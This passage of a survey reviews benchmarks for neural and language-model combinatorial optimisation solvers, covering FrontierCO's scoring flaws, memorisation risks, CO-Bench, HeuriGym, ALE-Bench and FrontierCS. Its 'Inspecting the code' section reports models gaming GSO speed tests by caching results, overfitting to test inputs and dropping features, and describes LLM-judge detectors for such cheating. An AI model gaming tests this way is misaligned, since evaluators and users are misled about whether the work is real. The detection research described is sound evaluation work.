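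Feng and colleagues found the same pattern across the eight problems. They write in their conference slides that the agents "rarely discover new algorithms" and that most of their gains come from configuring and coordinating existing ones better. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, which credits the agents with discovering novel strategies on hard instances.

Recombining known methods can still be useful when a problem has a new constraint and no specialised solver. In a separate test on asymmetric tours, where the trip from A to B may be longer than the trip back, FunSearch's program matched LKH-3 on the 31 easier instances. On the 33 harder ones, its gap was 3.52%, compared with 0.08% for LKH-3 and 15.46% for a recent neural solver.

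All of these programs came from o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, and nobody appears to have published FrontierCO results for 2026 models. The closest substitute is *FrontierOR* (2026), a different benchmark with 180 tasks taken from operations research papers. The strongest model tested on it, writing a program in one attempt, beat Gurobi on both solution quality and speed in 31% of cases. FrontierCO's agent scores are therefore best read as showing what one small model could do in 2025.

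### Ablations on the easy sets

Feng and colleagues removed the network from two neural solvers and measured the effect. Lower gaps are better.

| Solver | Easy tours | Solver | Easy facility location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-opt alone | 20.09% | SCIP alone | 6.50% |
| DIFUSCO with greedy decoding and 2-opt | 4.19% | SCIP guided by a network (GCNN) | 3.22% |
| LKH-3 | 0.03% | Gurobi | 0.00% |

Both networks helped, but the comparison for tours probably exaggerates how much, because the 2-opt baseline is unusually weak. Its primal gap of 20.09% corresponds to an optimality gap of about 25%, roughly that of the nearest-neighbour rule without local search. In Min and Gomes's tests, 2-opt had gaps of only 11% to 12%. Feng and colleagues don't say what tours their 2-opt started from. Even if its gap had been 11%, DIFUSCO's network would still have removed more than half of it.

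In another experiment in the paper, DIFUSCO with greedy decoding and no 2-opt had an average gap of about 18% on eleven TSPLIB instances. The experiments used different sets of instances, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the network and the local search did well only when combined.

The facility-location test is a cleaner comparison because both versions use the same classical solver, SCIP. SCIP solves integer programs by branch and bound. It picks a variable, splits the problem into cases according to that variable's value, and discards cases that can't contain a better solution. In the learned version, a neural network called GCNN chooses the variable. This halved SCIP's gap, although Gurobi solved the same instances to optimality in about five minutes each.

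Feng and colleagues conclude from the two ablations that networks can improve hand-written heuristics, but that the improvements usually appear when the heuristic is weak, and it is unclear whether strong heuristics would benefit. FrontierCO includes these ablations only for easy sets, but the claim about heuristic hacking concerns the hard sets.

In a third experiment, Feng and colleagues tested whether networks can learn structure that isn't local. They trained one network to predict which extra vertices belong to the best Steiner tree in graphs drawn on a plane, and another to do the same in graphs without such geometry. The first soon predicted well, while the second made no progress. They concluded that these networks rely on local patterns. However, the training graphs without geometry were based on hypercubes, which are highly symmetrical, so very different trees may have nearly the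 same total edge weight. That would make the vertices of one particular best tree hard for any method to predict.

### Decoders on the hard sets

FrontierCO does not prevent neural solvers from using hand-written decoders, and nearly all of them do. DIFUSCO finishes its tours with 2-opt. LEHD and SIL use the remaining time to destroy and rebuild parts of their solutions. The networks for facility location work inside SCIP.

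DeepACO is the clearest case because its network builds vehicle routes that Feng and colleagues then pass to HGS, the classical solver that serves as the baseline for the same problem. A good score for DeepACO could not have been credited to the network without running HGS from other starting routes. DeepACO did worse than HGS alone, with gaps of 4.42% on the easy set and 27.69% on the hard one. On the easy set it typically stopped after 50 seconds, while HGS ran for an hour. On the hard set, the reported spread is consistent with two failures out of ten and an average gap of about 9.6% on the rest.

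FrontierCO's hard instances kept the neural solvers' scores low, whatever decoder they used, so nobody will mistakenly credit the networks with good performance. But the benchmark doesn't show how much of a solver's score comes from its network. A future solver that combined a useless network with an excellent search could do very well on FrontierCO.

### Identical scores from different networks

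Three learned branching methods, tMDP, SORREL and GCNN, all have an average gap of 55.35% on hard facility location, with the same standard deviation of 21.7 points. On the easy set their gaps differ, at 3.54%, 3.46% and 3.22%. The most likely explanation is that on the hard set all three returned solutions that SCIP had found before the networks' choices could matter. Each hard instance has 2,000 sites and 2,000 customers, or four million possible pairs, so SCIP may have spent most of the hour on work before the first branching decision. Running SCIP alone on the hard set would test this inference, but the paper gives no such result.

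The two learned solvers for Steiner trees also have identical scores, 14.00% on the easy set and 13.10% on the hard one. Feng and colleagues trained one network by reinforcement learning and the other by supervised learning. Both pass their predictions to the Takahashi–Matsuyama algorithm, a classical method that starts from one of the vertices to be connected and repeatedly attaches the nearest remaining one by the shortest path. Two different networks are unlikely to make the same predictions on all 73 graphs, so perhaps the predictions had no effect on the algorithm's output.

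However, the standard deviations and solving times are identical too, and two separate runs rarely take exactly the same time, so it is at least as likely that the table prints one solver's results twice. Under either explanation, the scores give no evidence that the networks contributed anything, and a comparison with the decoder on its own is again missing.

### Hidden optima in the independent-set graphs

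The 16 hard independent-set graphs come from BHOSLIB ("Benchmarks with Hidden Optimum Solutions"). Each has a planted solution, as described earlier, made up of one hidden vertex from each fully connected group. No independent set can be larger, because it can contain at most one vertex per group. The generator adds random edges between groups, but never between two hidden vertices.

Each file name includes the size of the graph's largest independent set. The graph frb59-26-1 has 59 groups of 26 vertices, so its largest independent set has 59 vertices. BHOSLIB also lists these sizes beside the downloads. A solver still has to find the set, but researchers have done so many times for 15 of the 16 graphs. The *BHOSLIB benchmark set*, a copy of the collection kept by the IRIDIA laboratory at the Université libre de Bruxelles, lists solutions of the optimal size for all 15.

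Those 15 graphs are also within reach of existing heuristics. In *frb100-40 After Two Decades*, Uğurlu (2026) ran two local-search programs on the families these graphs belong to, with one processor core and ten minutes per run. The programs were NuMVC, which works on any graph, and ULSA+, which also uses information about which vertices form a group.

| Family | NuMVC: optimum found | NuMVC: median time | ULSA+: optimum found | ULSA+: median time |
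|---|---|---|---|---|
| frb50-23 | 125 of 125 runs | 25 seconds | 125 of 125 | 0.6 seconds |
| frb53-24 | 92 of 125 | 67 seconds | 125 of 125 | 1.2 seconds |
| frb59-26 | 124 of 125 | 367 seconds | 125 of 125 | 11 seconds |

NuMVC's median times count only the successful runs. KaMIS had a gap of 2.65% on the hard set as a whole, so it typically missed one or two vertices per graph. FrontierCO's classical baseline therefore performs well below what classical methods can achieve here, and the learned solvers are further behind classical methods than the results show.

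The remaining graph, frb100-40, really was an open challenge. Its maker published it in February 2005 and predicted that no ordinary computer would solve it in a reasonable time, such as a day, for at least 20 years. The best set found by local search grew from 96 vertices in 2005 to 97 in 2007, 98 in 2010 and 99 in 2014. In July 2026, one of 56 long runs of ULSA+ found a set of 100 after 45 hours. Uğurlu published the list of vertices, which anyone can check against the graph's 572,774 edges. The result was partly luck, since another 168 runs of almost three days each, using three programs, did not find a set of 100.

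CO-Bench's *FrontierCO / MIS /config.py*, the public file that contains the benchmark's scoring code for independent sets, still uses 98 as the reference for this graph. Feng and colleagues took their references from the IRIDIA copy, which had not recorded the set of 99 found in 2014. The scoring formula takes the absolute difference from the reference, so the mistake has an odd effect:

| Size of the set found | Gap according to the file |
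|---|---|
| 96 | 2.04% |
| 98 | 0.00% |
| 99 | 1.01% |
| 100 | 2.00% |

A program that finds an optimal set of 100 vertices scores nearly the same as one that stops at 96. The benchmark penalises progress on the one graph that had been open, although this changes a solver's average over the 16 graphs by little more than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Which other solutions are public

The easy independent-set graphs are even more exposed to memorisation than the hard ones. They come from IRIDIA's *DIMACS benchmark set*, which lists the vertices of the best-known solutions on the same page as their sizes. For C4000.5, it lists 44 different solutions.

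The hard set for vehicle routing consists of ten instances modelled on parcel delivery in Belgium, described in *The XL Instances for the Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem* (2026). CVRPLib publishes the best-known values, such as 4,373,322 for the instance Flanders2. Anyone can submit a better solution, which the library adds after checking it (Martinelli, *Updates*, 2026). The references for tours come from a public page about LKH, and some of those for Steiner trees come from SteinLib, another public library. The largest tours are too large to memorise, but some of the Steiner-tree graphs have only 64 vertices.

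Facility location and dominating sets are better protected against memorisation. A language model could not have memorised solutions as good as the references, because none were on record. For the hard facility-location instances, Gurobi's two-hour solutions were better than any that Feng and colleagues could find in the literature. The dominating-set graphs come from a 2025 competition and came without reference solutions.

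The scores show no sign that the agents recalled solutions. An agent that printed the best-known solutions would have had a gap of 0%, but the best agent's gap was 6.52% on hard vehicle routing and 4.02% on independent sets. Agents could still have recalled answers to a few instances without the averages showing it. The risk in these results is low more because of how the agents behaved than because of which instances were chosen, since many of the answers were available to learn. Hiding the evaluator during a run protects only that run, because the scoring file is now online with a reference value for every independent-set graph, and later models may have trained on it.

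### No graph with 8 million vertices

Feng and colleagues report that FrontierCO's independent-set graphs have up to 8 million vertices, compared with about 11,000 in earlier tests of learned solvers. Their summary of the easy set gives a range of 1,404 to 7,995,464 vertices, but no graph in the set is nearly as large as the upper figure. Both numbers appear to be edge counts that were doubled by mistake.

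The easy graphs are complements of graphs from a competition on finding cliques, which are sets of vertices that are all joined to one another. Taking the complement means swapping edges and non-edges, which turns every clique into an independent set. The largest of the original graphs, C4000.5, has 4,000 vertices and 4,000,268 edges, according to IRIDIA. Since 4,000 vertices form 7,998,000 pairs, the complement has

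7,998,000 − 4,000,268 = 3,997,732 edges,

and twice this number is 7,995,464. The lower end of the range works the same way. MANN_a27 has 378 vertices, which form 71,253 pairs, and 70,551 edges. Its complement has 702 edges, and twice 702 is 1,404. A program that counted each edge once from each end would produce both figures.

The easy graphs actually have between 125 and 4,000 vertices, and the hard ones also have at most 4,000. FrontierCO's independent-set graphs are smaller than the largest in the earlier tests that Feng and colleagues cite, and far smaller than the two-million-vertex graph on which Ahn and colleagues ran their solver in 2020. The mistake does not affect the scores, but the benchmark provides no evidence of how well learned solvers perform on independent-set problems with very large graphs.

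## Benchmarks for language-model agents that write solvers

FrontierCO's main defence is the difficulty of its instances, but the best-known solutions to many of them were public. Other benchmarks for LLM agents have used test instances that are hidden from the agent or regularly replaced, or problems that are less famous or have no known optimum. Researchers who study software speed have also begun to inspect the programs that agents write.

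### CO-Bench: hidden test instances

*CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 36 problems, including packing containers, scheduling airline crews and landing aircraft. Most of the problems come from OR-Library, a public collection that researchers have built over more than 30 years.

The agent starts with a description of the problem, an empty function to fill in and a set of development instances. It can submit up to 64 programs and receives each one's score on the development instances, but it never sees the test instances or the scoring code. The program with the best development score then gets ten seconds on one processor core for each test instance. The benchmark has 6,482 test instances in total.

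If h is the value of the program's solution and h* is the best-known value, the score is

s = min(|h|, |h*|) / max(|h|, |h*|).

A tour 25% longer than the reference scores 0.8, and an invalid or missing solution scores 0. When the solution and reference values have the same sign, the score s is 1 minus FrontierCO's primal gap, so a solution better than the reference also scores below 1. Sun and colleagues report that agents found such solutions on three problems.

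| Method | Average score | Problems with no invalid solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 0.316 | 25.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one attempt | 0.650 | 36.1% |
| o3-mini, best of many separate attempts | 0.774 | 47.2% |
| o3-mini, repeated revision of its best program | 0.840 | 55.6% |
| o3-mini with FunSearch | 0.842 | 50.0% |
| Human experts | 0.803 | 61.1% |

The human experts were the researchers themselves, who spent up to 30 minutes on each problem and could use any software, including AI. The agents therefore outperformed at most half an hour of a researcher's work per problem, which is a much lower standard than a specialised solver such as LKH-3. Gurobi is also a weak baseline here, probably because ten seconds is too short for many instances and every failure counts as zero.

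*Memory-Guided Tree Search with Cross-Branch Knowledge Transfer for LLM Solver Synthesis* (Haji, Delarosa Quiros and Najafirad, 2026) describes a newer agent, in which a language model tries several different algorithms in turn. After each one, the model writes a short summary of what failed, which it can read before choosing the next. On seven CO-Bench problems, the agent's final programs gave valid solutions for 96.7% of instances, 9.2 percentage points more than the best competing agent's. This figure isn't comparable with the last column of the table, where one invalid solution disqualifies a whole problem.

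Hiding the test instances stops an agent from tuning its program on them, but the language model may still have seen them in training, because OR-Library is public and the test set is fixed. The ten-second limit doesn't help, since a program can print a stored solution almost instantly.

### NPHardEval: new instances every month

*NPHardEval* (2023) relies on fresh instances. It has 900 questions, 100 for each of nine textbook tasks, at ten levels of difficulty. The tasks include the travelling salesman problem and graph colouring, as well as easier ones such as finding the shortest path between two points. A language model reads each instance as text and answers without writing a program, and an automatic checker marks the answer.

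The designers planned to generate new questions every month, but it is unclear whether they still do. As long as the updates continue, they protect well against stored answers but less well against training on earlier questions of the same nine types, a risk the paper also examines.

The nine tasks would be a poor test of agents that write solvers, because good programs for all of them have been public for decades. A defence based on new instances would suit such agents better if the problems were harder. Wang and colleagues plan a competition of this kind, with unseen instances and a fixed computing budget for every agent. It builds on a benchmark in which Gurobi fails to reach the optimum within an hour on 46% of the large instances.

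### HeuriGym: less familiar problems

*HeuriGym* (2025), which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented at the ICLR conference, leaves out famous problems such as the travelling salesman problem. The designers searched Google Scholar for each candidate problem and kept it only if the most-cited paper on it had fewer than 1,000 citations. Their nine problems include designing protein sequences, finding errors in genetic family trees and mapping a logic circuit onto a chip.

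The language model receives a formal description of the problem, the input and output file formats, and the name of the function to write, but no hint about which algorithm to use. Its program runs on about five small demonstration instances. The model then receives any error messages, along with the validity and objective value of each solution, and revises the program. The original experiments allowed ten rounds. The score is based on a separate set of larger instances withheld from the model. The benchmark has 218 instances in total.

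The score combines two numbers. The yield Y is the share of instances for which the program finds a valid solution. The quality Q is the average of min(1, c*/c) over those valid solutions only, where c is the program's cost and c* is the cost of an expert's solution. The combined score, the Quality-Yield Index, is their harmonic mean:

QYI = 2QY / (Q + Y).

Suppose a program finds valid solutions for six of ten instances. Three of them match the expert's cost, and three cost twice as much. Then

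Q = (3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.75,

Y = 6/10 = 0.6,

QYI = (2 × 0.75 × 0.6) / (0.75 + 0.6) = 0.67.

With the same reference costs, CO-Bench would give this program 0.45, because it averages over all ten instances and counts the four failures as zero. That average equals Q × Y, which is never higher than the QYI, so the same results look better under HeuriGym than under CO-Bench.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the first nine models, with a QYI of 0.62. A program that matched the experts on 45% of instances and failed on all the others would get the same score, so the index doesn't show that solutions are on average about 60% as effective as the experts', which is how *HeuriGym* interprets it. Telling the two cases apart requires separate figures for quality and yield, which the benchmark reports for each problem.

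More elaborate agents did worse. ReEvo, EoH and a third evolutionary method each scored about 0.45 with the same model, although the evolutionary method FunSearch had the highest average on CO-Bench. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor scores partly to the methods not passing error messages and validity checks back to the model. Programs for these problems also typically need more than 300 lines, while those methods were designed to write short functions.

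The project's website now covers 21 models, but the 12 newer ones had only five rounds of feedback. On the pickup-and-delivery problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.33 with five rounds and 0.42 with ten, so comparing final scores across the two groups probably favours the older models.

The limit of 1,000 citations selects less familiar problems, but a language model may still have been trained on many papers about them. The designers have kept hundreds of further instances private for future use. These would protect against stored solutions better than the citation limit does, though the limit does more to prevent a model from reproducing a textbook algorithm.

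### ALE-Bench: past programming contests

The 40 problems in *ALE-Bench* come from contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder, in which about 1,000 people typically compete to write the best program for a new optimisation problem. In one problem, the program has two seconds per instance to choose a fixed number of delivery requests from a long list and find a short route that collects each item before delivering it. No practical method finds the optimum for these problems, so the contests rank programs by score.

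The agent works under conditions close to a contestant's. It reads the problem statement, tests its programs on public instances or on new ones from the contest's generator, and can view pictures of its solutions. ALE-Bench scores the final program on private instances, finds where it would have ranked among the human contestants, and converts the rank into a performance number, usually between 0 and 3,500.

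The best model in 2025, o3, had an average performance of 1,044 when given a single answer and a few chances to correct errors, below the human average of 1,260. The smaller o4-mini averaged 1,520 after revising its programs for four hours, which would put it in the top 22% of contestants. AtCoder's own rating system would have placed it in the top 12%, but that system rewards a few excellent results and hardly penalises bad ones. Human contestants with a similar rating reached a performance of 1,600 in 56% of contests, compared with 33% for o4-mini.

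The benchmark's designers also built an agent, ALE-Agent, and tested it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten of the problems. Its basic version averaged 1,167. Adding advice about standard techniques such as simulated annealing raised the average to 1,264, and a much wider search over candidate programs raised it to 1,879. The full agent wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, far more than a person could. It did much better in contests lasting a few hours (2,285) than in those lasting one or two weeks (1,474), where people have time to develop more sophisticated ideas.

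Strong entries to past contests may be public, so a language model could have read a winning program or a discussion of it. The designers' checks for this, described earlier, found no sign that it had raised the scores. Live contests avoid the issue because their problems are new. In July 2025, a system from OpenAI finished second to a human in the heuristic contest at the AtCoder World Tour Finals. The system can't have memorised an answer to that problem, though it could still draw on published work about similar ones.

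### FrontierCS: unknown optima

*FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) contains 156 problems for which nobody knows the optimum or a practical way to compute it. 107 are algorithmic problems, mostly adapted from programming contests, and 49 come from computer science research. One task is to pack irregular blocks into a rectangle as tightly as possible. In one example, an expert's program filled 87% of the rectangle and GPT-5's filled 47%.

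In the original tests, a model read the problem and wrote one program, which it could not run or revise. The program then ran on generated instances. Each problem has its own scoring rule, but most compare the solution with a trivial baseline and an expert's solution. In a problem about packing valuable items into a bag, for example, the score is

100 × (v − v_base) / (v_ref − v_base),

limited to the range from 0 to 100. Here v is the value of the packed items, v_base is the value from a simple greedy rule, and v_ref is the value from the expert's program. If the greedy rule reaches 800 and the expert 1,000, a program that reaches 950 scores 75. It is only 5% worse than the expert but loses 25 points. Scores on FrontierCS therefore look much lower than CO-Bench scores for solutions of similar quality.

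On the algorithmic problems, Gemini 3.0 Pro had the highest average score of the models, 29.4, compared with 95.4 for human experts. Keeping the best of five attempts raised its average to 52.1. Small hints also affected scores. When Mang and colleagues told GPT-5 to represent the rectangle in the packing problem as a grid, the share of its programs that scored zero fell from about 30% to 10%, and most scored between 80 and 85.

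By February 2026, the benchmark had grown to 172 problems (*AdaEvolve*, 2026; *EvoX*, 2026). In *AdaEvolve*, GPT-5's mean score was 20.6 with a single call and 61.3 with 50 calls, in which a search procedure repeatedly selected programs for it to improve. Its median score rose from 0 to 75. Part of the large gap between the best models and human experts in the original paper therefore comes from giving each model one attempt without feedback.

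If the search used the same scoring code and instances as the final evaluation, part of this gain could come from overfitting to them. Unknown optima do not protect a benchmark against this. Its protection against stored solutions comes mainly from its generators, which can produce new instances.

Agents may also get help from the original contest problems and their published solutions. Mang and colleagues changed the objectives and scoring, so an old program may no longer do well, but its main idea might still help. They also plan to add problems, make instances harder and improve the expert solutions over time. This keeps the benchmark useful, but scores have to be reported with a version number.

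### Revising an answer or starting again

Agents on all these benchmarks improve with more attempts. This could be because they learn from feedback or because they have more chances to succeed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPT-BENCH*, tried to separate these explanations by comparing attempts in which a model saw its earlier answers and their results with attempts in which it started again with no memory of them.

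They tested 19 models on ten NP-hard problems and 20 machine-learning tasks. For the NP-hard problems, the models wrote out solutions directly, such as a list of cities, instead of writing programs. Of the ten larger models, most of them proprietary, GPT-4o benefited most from memory on the machine-learning tasks. After 20 attempts, it did better with memory on 18 of the 20 machine-learning tasks but on only four of the ten NP-hard problems. Across the ten larger models, results were better with memory in 69% of the comparisons on machine-learning tasks and 56% of those on NP-hard problems.

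Li and colleagues suggest that the feedback is less informative for NP-hard problems. A message that a route visits a city twice shows that the route is wrong but gives little indication of how to improve it. They also saw models discard a nearly valid route and start again when a person would have repaired one connection.

The result may not carry over to agents that write programs. In CO-Bench, o3-mini did better by revising its best program than by keeping the best of many separate attempts. A program may be easier to improve than a list of cities because a model can change its parts one at a time. The models in *OPT-BENCH* are also old by 2026 standards. Even so, a comparison with separate attempts is worth including in any agent study, because in CO-Bench keeping the best attempt did as well as ReEvo and better than another purpose-built agent.

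### Asking for faster solvers

Language models can either write a search algorithm or describe the problem to an existing solver. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* compared three approaches on 100 problems with 4,577 instances. In the first, the model wrote the whole algorithm in Python. In the second, it used Python to describe the problem to OR-Tools, an open-source solver from Google. In the third, it described the problem in MiniZinc, a language designed for this purpose, and OR-Tools again did the search.

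Each model was tested with a plain prompt for a correct solver and with a speed prompt, which added suggestions for making the solver faster, such as tighter bounds or a better search order. The table gives the percentage of instances solved correctly within 256 seconds, first with the plain prompt and then with the speed prompt.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
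| Python algorithm | 29.1 → 29.5 | 63.4 → 63.0 | 60.6 → 64.0 |
| OR-Tools from Python | 43.9 → 36.5 | 70.2 → 71.1 | 71.6 → 72.2 |
| OR-Tools from MiniZinc | 30.0 → 26.9 | 52.2 → 54.1 | 54.4 → 50.8 |

Asking for speed clearly hurt only DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest of the three models, and only when it used OR-Tools. The two stronger models gained or lost at most 3.6 percentage points. The median speed-ups were also small, between 3% and 12%, and many instances took longer.

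An inspection of the programs revealed several recurring mistakes. Some programs added a bound that the model had not proved, which could exclude the correct solution. Correctness fell by an average of 6.7 percentage points when DeepSeek-V3.2 added such bounds, but rose by 2.8 when GPT-5.3-Codex did, because its bounds were usually right. Other programs replaced a complete search with a local one that could miss the optimum.

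The second mistake counts so heavily because the benchmark accepts only optimal solutions to optimisation problems, so a tour 0.1% too long scores the same as no tour. CO-Bench would give that tour 0.999. The results are a good reason to check a model's shortcuts when a problem needs an exact answer. They give little evidence on whether heuristics help on large instances, where nobody expects the optimum.

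### Inspecting the code

None of the defences so far can establish how a program got its score. The most developed method for inspecting programs automatically comes from GSO, a benchmark that tests models on speeding up software rather than on combinatorial problems. Its more than 100 tasks are based on improvements that programmers made to real software. As Epoch AI explains, a model receives the code from before the improvement and has to make it faster. It succeeds if the software still passes its tests and the speed-up is at least 95% of the human's.

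Shetty and Jain (2025) found that some models passed the tests by gaming them. These models stored results from earlier calls, fitted their code to the particular test inputs or removed features to save time. To detect such cases, Shetty and Jain built HackDetector, which gives GPT-5 the tests, the human's change, the model's change and a set of written criteria. GPT-5 judges several times, independently, whether the model's change is a genuine improvement, and HackDetector uses the majority verdict. If four of five verdicts are "gaming", it records that label with 80% confidence.

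This method classified an average of 30% of a model's solutions as attempts to game the benchmark. Some of these failed the ordinary tests, but 18% of all solutions gamed the benchmark and passed. For o3, this figure was as high as 30%. Many of the hacks did not reach the required speed-up, so their effect on the final scores was smaller. GSO's leaderboard now has a separate column that penalises the hacks HackDetector finds.

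Shetty and Jain tuned the system by checking hundreds of detected hacks by hand. However, the confidence figure measures only how consistently GPT-5 answers, and the model may make the same mistake five times. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) supports the general approach. It compared ways of detecting cheating on ordinary programming problems and found that a language-model judge worked very well in clear cases. Adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

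Testing combinatorial solvers on hidden instances would expose a program that stores answers to its practice instances, because it would do badly on new ones. Code inspection would still be needed to find a stored best tour for a public test instance, because the program would do well on that instance. The inspection criteria would need to name the behaviour precisely, for example a long list of constants or a check for one particular instance. They should not penalise a program for saving intermediate results while it solves an instance, which is a normal technique.

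Inspecting the code is less useful for detecting ordinary overfitting, because settings that suit the practice instances too closely may look reasonable. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies this kind of failure by having agents improve their programs on one set of tasks and testing the programs on another. Its experiments cover algorithm design and GPU code.

### Credit for known algorithms

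Most of the programs in these studies use published methods. Sun and colleagues followed one agent as it worked on the travelling salesman problem for 64 rounds. It first made its code more efficient, then added random changes to escape dead ends, and finally adopted simulated annealing. The researchers noted a "lack of algorithmic novelty" but judged the agent very good at applying established techniques.

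There is a strong case for giving full credit to agents that call an existing solver. As with a disclosed decoder, someone who only needs good solutions has no reason to care where the method came from, and choosing a suitable method is a large part of an expert's skill. In CO-Bench, the human experts could use any existing package. Calling a solver is also often the safer choice. With the plain prompt in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, all three models solved 7 to 15 percentage points more instances when they used OR-Tools from Python than when they wrote their own algorithm. Gurobi scored 0.316 on CO-Bench, so access to a solver does not guarantee a high score.

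The case against full credit applies when a researcher presents the score as evidence that language models can invent algorithms, because a program built on a published method can't establish that. ALE-Agent's designers put advice about simulated annealing into the prompt, so in that version the model did not even need to recall the idea.

Both views are reasonable if the score is kept separate from the claim about invention. The complete program should get full credit for its solutions. To measure what the agent added, a researcher could compare the program with a standard implementation of the same algorithm, given the same time limit and tuned on the same practice instances. If the agent's program beats ordinary simulated annealing by a wide margin, the agent has contributed something, even if it has not invented a new method. If the two programs perform equally well, the agent has saved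 a programmer some work.

This comparison requires knowing which algorithm produced each solution, which is not always obvious. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, models told to use OR-Tools sometimes added their own search as a fallback for hard instances. The researchers forbade this because they could not otherwise have told whether a solution came from OR-Tools or from the model's own search.
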